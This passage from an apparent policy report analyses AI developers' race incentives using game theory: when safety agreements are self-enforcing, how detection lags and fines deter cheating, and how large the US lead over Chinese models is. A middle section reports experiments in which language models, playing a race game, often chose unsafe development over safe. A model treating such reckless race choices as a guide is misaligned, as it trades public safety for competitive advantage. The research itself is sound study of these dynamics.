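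A developer that quietly dropped the measure would gain the 0.77% for arriving earlier and lose almost as much to the added hazard. The gain is slightly larger because a month of delay is worth slightly less once research has slowed. Gan's refitted values for other racing speeds imply that *V*, the value of a month of delay, is 6.8% at 25% research and 8.9% at 75%. Interpolating gives about 8.1% at 47.5% research, so the developer would come out ahead by roughly 0.005% of its stake.

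| Delay that all three accept | Joint benefit to each | Reward for cheating | Added hazard the cheat bears | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 months | 2.2% | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.005% |
| 3 months | 25% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 0.5% |

The longer delay is about eleven times the shorter one. The joint benefit also grows about elevenfold, but the temptation to cheat grows a hundredfold. When the restraint is small, the benefit is proportional to its size (first order) and the temptation to its square (second order), so halving the restraint halves what the group gains and quarters what a cheat gains.

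Economists know the same pattern from cartels. The chapter on implicit cartels in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* analyses firms that choose how much to produce, period after period, with no court to enforce a deal. Suppose that two firms have no production costs and that the price is 1 minus their total output. When they compete, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9 per period. If both cut output by a small amount *ε*, the chapter's formulas give each firm an additional profit of

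*ε*/3 − 2*ε*²

while a firm that breaks the deal and produces whatever suits it best earns a further

9*ε*²/4

in that period. For small *ε* the first expression is much larger than the second.

Whether the firms can keep such a deal depends on how much they care about the future. If one cheats, the other goes back to competing, and the cheat loses the extra profit in every later period. Economists express patience as a discount factor, the weight a firm gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. The firms need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain a full cartel, in which each cuts its output from 1/3 to 1/4. To sustain a tenth of that cut, they need only 0.056, so even very impatient firms could keep the deal, and it would bring them 19% of the cartel's extra profit. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, firms too impatient for the full cartel can aim for a smaller gain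 they can sustain.

The incentives inside a cartel have the same structure as those inside a group that exercises restraint for safety, although a cartel's restraint harms its customers and restraint in safety should benefit outsiders. The argument depends on each party having already chosen what is best for itself, and on payoffs changing smoothly around that choice. A small change in a party's own behaviour then barely affects its own payoff, while the same change by everyone else affects it considerably.

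### Where the argument fails

Smooth payoffs are a strong assumption, and they are missing from an exercise in the cartel chapter where two firms compete on price and the cheaper one gets every customer. If the firms share the monopoly price, each earns 1/8. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost 1/4, so the deal needs a discount factor of at least 1/2. A more modest deal needs the same discount factor, because at any agreed price above cost, a tiny undercut nearly doubles the firm's profit.

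A winner-take-all race has the same defect. The next table shows how much a developer gains, before counting the added hazard, by skipping a measure that its two rivals keep. The contest sensitivity varies, and everything else is as in Gan's baseline.

| Contest sensitivity | Effect of a month's lead on the odds | Gain from skipping a 0.28-month measure | Gain from skipping a 3-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|
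| 0.075 (baseline) | × 1.08 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 0.75 | × 2.1 | 7% | 75% |
| 7.5 | × 1,800 | 71% | 102% |
| First to arrive always wins | Decisive | 100% | 102% |

In the top row, the larger measure is about eleven times as tempting to skip as the smaller one. In the bottom row, the two are almost equally tempting to skip, because a developer with a one-day lead wins the whole prize, which doubles its stake. Reducing the burden of a safety measure is then nearly useless for stopping developers from skipping it, unless the burden falls to zero.

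So a lot depends on whether AI is more like the top row or the bottom row. Customers already switch between AI models and use several at once, which suggests the top row. People who believe that the first developer to automate AI research will suddenly pull ahead and become uncatchable would choose the bottom row. A race can also contain smaller winner-take-all contests, such as a single large contract that goes to whichever company has the best model that week.

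The argument also fails if developers are already going as fast as they can. At twice the baseline sensitivity, the three developers reach the 95% limit and would go faster if they could. Each day of delay therefore harms them more than the reduced danger benefits them, so the temptation to skip even a small measure is proportional to its size. Short takeoff periods cause a similar problem. When the period is shorter than about 13 months, Gan finds no contest sensitivity at which 50% research is an equilibrium. With a nine-month period, a developer whose rivals choose 50% does better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible.

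The failure most likely to matter in practice is disagreement about the danger. The cancellation of the 0.77% depends entirely on the developer believing in the hazard it would avoid. Keep the contest sensitivity at 0.075 and the starting point at 50% research, and vary only what a developer believes about the probability of catastrophe at full speed:

| Believed probability of catastrophe | Gain if all three keep the 0.28-month measure | Gain from being the only one to skip it |
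|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.2% | 0.005% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 0% | −0.07% | 0.77% |

A developer in the middle row sees some benefit in the agreement and a bigger benefit in cheating on it. A developer in the bottom row sees no reason for an agreement, because it thinks the measure only causes delay. Heads of companies can hold any of these views, and may not say what they believe. One sceptic among three developers is enough to raise the gain from skipping the measure from a trivial amount to billions of dollars, even though the measure delays a developer by only eight days.

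The second-order argument therefore holds only if developers take the danger seriously and a few days will not decide the race.

### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports results that give some reason to doubt that people weigh gains against dangers roughly as the formulas do, which equilibrium reasoning assumes. Pairs of people recruited online played rival companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

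Unsafe choices exposed the winner, but not the loser, to a setback. A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no difference. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its difference from the other groups is only just statistically significant, and it disappears in the regressions that control for players' characteristics. A test of each person's appetite for risk, taken before the race, did not predict unsafe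 choices.

Raising the danger from 60% to 90% thus changed nothing, although a player who was unsafe throughout was four times as likely to keep the prize in the 60% group as in the 90% group. This counts against any scheme that relies on making developers aware of their own risk. The payoffs may partly explain the result. If one of two otherwise safe players makes a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, at a ninth of the maximum risk. The expected payoff is then 109 units in the 10% group, 103 in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, against 59 if both had stayed safe. A half-step lead is therefore worth about 40 to 50 units in all three groups. Because the experiment is a winner-take-all contest, the second-order argument would not predict restraint in it.

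The rival's last move predicted unsafe choices better than falling behind did, although the study's title emphasizes falling behind. In the simpler of the regressions that include the history of play, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence for an effect of position is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead went with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, a larger lead went with higher odds of another one. All of this analysis was exploratory. It shows only associations, because a player's current choice depends on the whole history of the race, so no single earlier move can be isolated as the cause.

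Imitation of this kind makes a small breach more dangerous than the developer's gain from it would suggest. A developer might gain almost nothing by dropping a measure and still lead a series of rivals to do the same. More hopefully, players were also more likely to be safe after a rival had been safe.

Unlike real companies, the participants played for a few pounds, had one opponent and could not talk or make a deal. The setback hit only the winner, so a player's carelessness could not harm a rival, as it can in Gan's model. Unsafe development was also 50% faster, which is a large gain from skipping safety. Nobody seems to have tested the argument directly, with a measure that slows players by 2 or 3% in a race where a narrow lead is not decisive.

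### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared seven models, with 60 player records each, against the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

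Some of the models responded to danger much more than people did. The table shows the rate of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk, for people and for the five models with published figures at every level. The human rates leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
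| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the extreme case, choosing unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. A theoretical benchmark for this game, in which successful strategies spread through a population, has a similarly sharp switch, with 99% unsafe choices at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People made unsafe choices 56% of the time, far above the benchmark's 2%.

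Pham and colleagues also reanalysed the human choices with a different statistical method. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight, and the gap between the players accounted for 14%. This supports the interpretation that people were mostly reacting to each other, though both analyses use the same data. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended mainly on the gap.

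In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly changed, at 84% and 87%. A sentence in the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk had a much greater effect than position did. In the two-player race, changing that sentence from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An effect this large makes it doubtful that a language model has a "natural" rate of unsafe choices.

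It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The team tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison did not include Qwen2.5-7B and may well be better at this. Some results also rest on only ten races per condition.

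*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a much broader test, points to the same spread among models. It gave 15 somewhat older models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on simple two-player games. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together 61% of the time. The figure was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts, a narrower gap than theory would suggest. But individual models differed enormously. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. A company that asked an AI model whether to keep a safety measure could get opposite advice depending on the model.

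## Judging whether an agreement would hold without outside enforcement

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each developer keeps, without a court or regulator to enforce it, because breaking it would leave that developer worse off. Such an agreement is possible only if the developers are better off with it than without it.

### When restraint is worth having

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked out this condition for a race of *W* steps. A team that takes precautions completes one step per round, and a team that skips them completes *s* steps. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together split it. A team that skips precautions throughout the race has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has won. Teams also earn a little in each round and pay a little for precautions. In a short race, which Han and colleagues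 call the early regime, the prize is so much larger than these sums that they can be left out of the calculation.

The table gives each team's average payoff per round, as a multiple of *B*/*W*, when skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5).

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff | If *p* = 60% | If *p* = 70% | If *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
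| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p*)*s* | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The speed *s* appears in the payoffs because a faster team collects the prize in fewer rounds. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is more than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

or 33% when *s* is 1.5. Below that level, the teams themselves prefer universal haste, because they get the prize sooner and the danger is too small to outweigh this.

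Han and colleagues then asked when safety would spread unaided through a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. Safety has the advantage if a safe team earns more than an unsafe one against a rival that is equally likely to be either. Adding up the rows of the table, this requires 1/2 to be more than (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

which is 78% when *s* is 1.5. Between 33% and 78%, every team would be better off if all of them were careful, yet copying drives them towards haste. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper cutoff rises to 94%, and the lower one stays where it is.

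An agreement between two developers can hold at a lower risk than safety needs to spread unaided. A team that cheats on a careful rival gets (1 − *p*)*s* instead of 1/2, so cheating leaves it worse off once the risk *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67%. At a risk of 60%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise without enforcement would fail. At 70%, it is an assurance game, in which two developers who trusted each other would both keep their word, even though safety would not spread by imitation.

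A small safety burden changes some of these cutoffs much more than others. The measure that takes 2.5% of compute delays a developer by eight or nine days in 18 months, so skipping it gives an *s* of about 1.016. Everyone taking the measure is then better than everyone skipping it at any risk above 1.5%. But because the race is winner-take-all, a developer still gains by cheating on a careful rival until the risk reaches 51%. Safety spreads without enforcement only above 67%.

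For the same reason, starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move does not help. The copier always finishes slightly behind. Copying works much better in a very long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. In the paper's main example, with no monitoring, copying has the advantage over haste at any risk above 25%, while unconditional safety has it only above 64%. The teams collectively prefer safety only above 50%, so between 25% and 50% they can end up more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in that range. That follows only if nothing matters except the teams' own winnings. Counting harm to anyone else would lower the 50% threshold.

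### A race against a rising safety threshold

Real developers can slow down or speed up as they learn what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two developers each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's readiness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of catastrophe while the more advanced developer's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk, which may grow with the distance, of a catastrophe that permanently ends both developers' profits. The follower's capability does not add to this risk. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the risk continues until the threshold catches up with its existing systems.

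A developer's profit at each moment is

e^(*αA* − *βA*′)

where *A* is its own capability and *A*′ is its rival's. Its own progress at full speed therefore makes its profit grow at the rate *α*, and its rival's makes it shrink at the smaller rate *β*. Developers discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Pacing, in this model, means that both developers move along the threshold at speed *g*. Their profits then grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) with no danger, so each developer's future is worth

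*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

per unit of current profit. If both race from the threshold instead, profits grow faster but may end at any time, and each developer's future is worth

*R* = 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

where *λ* is the hazard. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, *λ* stands for the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

Comparing the two values gives the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is the extra profit growth each developer gets when both race. Pacing is worth more to both if the hazard *λ* exceeds this cutoff. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing from full speed to *g* while its rival keeps racing. Above that, the leader prefers to slow down even though its rival does not. The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)*β*, the amount by which one developer's extra speed reduces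 the other's profit growth.

In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and pacing is worth 0.4.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | What pacing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Outside enforcement |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Each developer expects the other to pace |
| Above 1 | Pacing; universal racing no longer holds | Little beyond seeing what the rival does |

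At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to a developer and pacing is worth 0.4. A developer that races gets at least 0.417 whatever its rival does, so no threat from the rival can keep it pacing. A government that forced the developers to pace would protect other people but leave the developers worse off.

### Why expectations decide the middle range

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 to each developer and racing 0.345, so both have good reason to agree to pace. Suppose one developer is on the safety threshold with a small lead of 0.1 units of capability. It considers slowing to the pace of safety until its rival catches up, which takes 0.2 time units. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader resumes racing too, slowing down yields the leader 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. The leader would give up its lead for a short period of safety, so it should not slow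 down against such a rival.

If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.3699. The leader stands to lose about 0.005 and gain about 0.025, so slowing makes sense if the leader thinks the chance of the rival pacing is above 17%. That is far below the 80% required in the one-shot assurance game at the start of the report. Here the leader can watch what the rival does and resume racing, so it loses only a small lead if the rival doesn't pace.

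In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a related model. The executives' stated preferences fit a hazard above the lower cutoff, but they are weak evidence of what either would do, since neither had to stop anything.

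Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so a plan to race in every situation is no longer credible. Pacing remains an equilibrium. But two developers that are exactly level can still be stuck racing. If only one slows, the frontier advances just as fast, and the one that slowed falls behind without reducing the danger.

Tan (2025) makes a much more pessimistic argument about this problem in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model of a race to deploy human-level general AI, a failure ruins every player, whoever caused it. Each player therefore faces the cost of ruin whether it deploys or waits, and that cost cancels out when the player compares the two options. Players deploy even when the expected result is negative, and Tan calls these cases the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe doesn't change the players'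 decisions, but it makes the expected result negative in more cases, so the region grows.

The cancellation depends on the rival pressing ahead regardless. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default and second place is worth almost nothing. If the rival would slow down in response to a developer slowing down, that developer's restraint changes the total danger and the cancellation no longer holds. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins and can cooperate stably once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Whether restraint would last therefore depends on both the size of the danger and whether developers can show that they will respond to each other.

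### Starting late and speeding up safety

An agreement also has to begin before capability gets far ahead of safety. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched developers would rather race forever than pause if they are more than 0.06 units above the threshold. Racing from the threshold takes them that far in 0.12 time units. Pausing is then no longer worthwhile to them because they would be in danger for too long while safety caught up.

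Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves them to 0.25 and 0.5, so at a hazard of 0.6, where racing and pacing were both possible, universal racing no longer holds. A developer gains less from racing when safety nearly keeps up with capability. But if the hazard grows in proportion to distance, Fudenberg and Koh find that a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Patience also helps in that case, because patient developers give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

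A self-enforcing agreement can still be unsafe. If *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, two developers in the middle range can agree to take turns racing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. A stable arrangement between AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that the public is well protected.

### How quickly cheating has to come to light

In the setup so far, each developer sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, companies keep new models private while they test them and use them in their own research, so rivals learn about progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and stays hidden from rivals.

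Suppose the developers agree to pace, and each will race for ever if it discovers that the other has cheated. A developer that starts racing in secret advances at speed 1 against its rival's *g* for *L* time units. The rival then finds out and races too, but it never closes the gap of (1 − *g*)*L*. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*mL*))/*m* + e^(−*mL*)/*n*

where *m* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *n* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The first term is the profit from models developed while the rival was still pacing, and the second is the profit from those developed after it began to race. The expression also allows for the chance that a catastrophe ends everything.

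The agreement holds as long as cheating is worth no more than pacing, so the longest tolerable detection lag solves *B*(*L*) = *P*. Rearranging gives

e^(−*mL*) = *n*(1 − *mP*)/(*n* − *m*)

At a hazard of 0.9, *m* is 2.4, *n* is 2.9 and *P* is 0.4. The right-hand side is 2.9 × 0.04/0.5 = 0.232, so *L* is −ln(0.232)/2.4 ≈ 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.832 and *L* is only 0.09.

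| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag | Cheat's lasting lead in capability | Increase in its profits over an even race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 36% |
| 1 or more | No limit | – | – |

At a hazard of 0.6, a developer that cheats needs only a lasting 4% increase in profits to make the race that follows worthwhile. At 0.9 it needs 36%, and building the necessary lead in secret takes about seven times as long. An agreement therefore needs much faster detection in a moderately dangerous race than in a very dangerous one. Developers are also most likely to disagree about whether they need an agreement when the danger is moderate.

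The model's time unit has no fixed length. If it is a year, the tolerable lag is about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and one month at 0.6, but developers then value profits a year away at only 5% of profits today. Dividing every rate by ten gives a more normal discount rate of 30% a year. The hazards become 9% and 6% a year, and the tolerable lags grow to about six years at the higher hazard and ten and a half months at the lower. But a developer's own progress would then add only 20% a year to its profits, which is slow for a leading AI company. These figures show how the tolerable lag depends on the hazard, but they are not a basis for choosing a reporting deadline.

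*Racing to Ruin* shows that faster detection can sometimes do harm. In its model, a developer that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. A very long average delay can make endless racing an equilibrium, because a developer that stopped would wait too long for the other to follow. With a hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, and profits that grow at 0.5 with a developer's own progress and shrink at 0.25 with its rival's, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 time units. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each developer prefers that the other stop first.

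Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a developer is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. Two developers can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news that a developer has stopped helps the one that stops first. But it also means that a developer loses less by breaking an agreement to stop together and racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

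For example, suppose each developer gives its rival an 8% chance of being willing to stop. They can sustain a joint stop if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 time units. If monitoring cuts the delay to 1, they no longer can, because each would rather wait for proof. Once the delay falls below about 0.56, a developer is willing to stop first. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore leave two distrustful developers worse off than no improvement. This effect disappears when trust is high enough, which in this example means a chance of about 12%.

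### What the calculations assume

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two developers. A third would also have to keep to the agreed pace, since a single racer can push the frontier above the threshold. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that competition cannot push the frontier past a certain point extends to more than two firms when stops are immediately visible, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. Han and colleagues' cutoff of 94% for five teams suggests that restraint is much harder to start in a larger group.

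The developers in the model also know the hazard and agree on it. A developer that estimated the hazard at 0.4 would race, no matter how high its rival's estimate was. Real companies disagree about the hazard and about where the safety threshold lies. They would have to agree on both, and there is no accepted way to measure the threshold.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at a fixed speed, *g*, whatever the developers do. In practice, developers pay for much of the safety research, so companies that agreed to pace could spend more on it and raise *g*, which would make their agreement easier to keep. But each would also be tempted to let the other pay. If safety researchers need the newest AI systems to make progress, slowing capability could slow safety too, and pacing would then take longer than the paper's model implies.

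The payoffs cover only the developers. Fudenberg and Koh note that developers would find pacing easier to sustain if they gave some weight to society's losses. A liability law could have that effect even if they cared no more about the public than before.

### How large a penalty has to be

When a developer would gain by cheating even after counting its rivals' response, an outside penalty can make up the difference. If the cheat keeps what it gained, the rule is

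penalty × chance of detection > temptation

The table applies this rule to the measure that takes 2.5% of compute. It gives the smallest penalty, as a share of the developer's stake, that would deter a developer from skipping the measure.

| Believed probability of catastrophe | Temptation | If detection is certain | If detection is 50% likely | If detection is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
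| 25% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 0% | 0.77% | 0.77% | 1.5% | 7.7% |

The collapse of the agreement can be part of the penalty for cheating. A developer that puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% gains 0.4% of its stake if all three keep the measure, and a further 0.6% if it alone skips it. Suppose these gains build up evenly over an 18-month race, and the others drop the measure as soon as they discover the cheating. The developer then does better by cheating than by complying only if it goes undetected for more than 40% of the race, or about seven months. A developer that sees no danger benefits slightly when the agreement ends, so only an outside penalty can deter it.

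Regulators often set fines as a share of turnover, while the gain from cheating depends on what the company expects to be worth. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, the usual ceiling for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, exceeds a gain of 0.77% of the company's value only if the company is worth less than 3.9 times its turnover. If cheating has a 50% chance of being detected, the company must be worth less than about twice its turnover for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

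Leading AI companies are worth far more than that. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026 valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. A sceptical company of that value could gain 0.77% of it, or about $13.5 billion, by skipping the measure. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Even if all of that revenue had been Anthropic's, a fine of 3% of turnover would have come to $3 billion, less than a quarter of the gain. The fine would have had to be 13.5% of turnover to match the gain, even if violations were certain to be detected. Market value is only a rough measure of a company's stake, but it would have to overstate that stake more than fourfold for the 3% fine to exceed the gain.

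Penalizing a cheating company with a delay avoids this mismatch, because the company's loss rises automatically with the value of a head start. The safety measure takes 0.28 months, or eight to nine days, so a regulator that was certain to catch a company skipping it could cancel the gain by halting the company's capability research for that long. If the chance of detection were 50%, the halt would have to last about 17 days, and at 10% nearly three months.

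Larger restraints need much larger penalties. At the pace that is best for the developers as a group, a developer that cheats gains 2.75% of its stake for each month it saves and adds only about 0.08% to the hazard, so its net gain from the first month alone is nearly 2.7%. Gan therefore expects that a voluntary pledge to keep to that pace would fail. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising safety controls and outside audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the signatories have as much reason to race as before.

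Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause. In Tan's two-player model, liability removes the incentive to deploy recklessly only if it is at least as large as both players' combined loss. No court could collect that much after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the court. Tan argues that the prospect of liability would still deter developers, because they cannot know whether a failure will be small enough that someone could still sue them. A fine for skipping the safety measure depends less on that uncertainty, since a regulator can collect it before anything goes wrong.

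## Deciding which developers must take part

An agreement binds only the developers that join it. Suppose the participants accept a safety measure that delays them by a month, while an outsider continues at full speed. If they started six months ahead, they would still lead by five months, but the outsider would overtake them if their lead were only two weeks. So the first test of an agreement is whether the delay is shorter than the participants' lead over the nearest developer outside it.

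A single American company has very little lead to give up. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many measures of AI capability. Google and OpenAI traded the top score three times between December 2025 and March 2026, and until March neither held it for more than about ten weeks. If an agreement had left out either company, its members would have had a lead of only weeks over that company. Once all the leading American companies join, the closest competitors outside the agreement are Chinese developers, many of which publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

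### The gap to Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's index. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found them four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

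In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the gap closed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The American lead therefore depends on the skill, and an agreement about hacking risks can draw on a larger lead than an agreement about coding tools can.

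Estimates from the autumn are higher than four months. In October, the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

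All of these figures are rough. Capabilities jump with each release, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly, and the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap depends on the choice of comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older, and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. The confidence interval for its score runs from below GPT-5's score almost to that of the best American model that month.

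The next table sets some of the safety costs from earlier sections against a lead of four, seven or nine months.

| Safety cost | Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure that takes 2.5% of compute | 0.28 months | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| First-version classifiers | 6 weeks | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| Amodei's proposed wait between models, at its longest | 90 days | 74% | 42% | 33% |
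| Pause while safety research catches up | 12 months | 300% | 171% | 133% |

The leading American companies could absorb the delay from any of the first three without Chinese agreement, at least once. A year's pause would be longer than their lead on any of these estimates.

### Spending the same lead twice

A developer that must wait 90 days before every new generation of models pays the cost again each time. Let *L* be the lead, *d* the delay per generation, and *φ* the share of each delay that passes on to the outsider. Some of it passes on if the outsider learns from the participants' models, because it then has less to copy when they slow down. After *n* generations the remaining lead is

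*L* − *nd*(1 − *φ*)

If the participants have a seven-month lead and each delay lasts three months, an outsider that learns nothing from them (*φ* = 0) overtakes them during the third delay. If half of each delay passes on to the outsider, the lead lasts until the fifth. A steady slowdown also uses up the lead. If the outsider keeps up the participants' old pace, a six-month lead lasts five years when the participants slow by 10%, but only one year when they halve their speed.

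The American advantage in compute could help rebuild a lead. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect the Chinese centre to stay far behind until at least 2028.

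If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, seven times the compute makes research about 2.6 times as fast. The gap should then have widened quickly since 2023, but it hasn't. This may be partly because Chinese companies used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the US government and American companies moved to block all three practices in November. Blocking them should lengthen the lead. But a Chinese developer that can no longer copy American models won't slow down when the Americans do, so *φ* falls and each delay shortens the lead by more.

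Several policy proposals treat the US lead over China as time that can be used for safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the lead to allow more time for managing risks, and Anthropic has argued that a large lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts that there is room to slow down but says the United States should secure Chinese restraint in return. The arithmetic supports that condition if the restraint is to last.

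### The smallest group that gains
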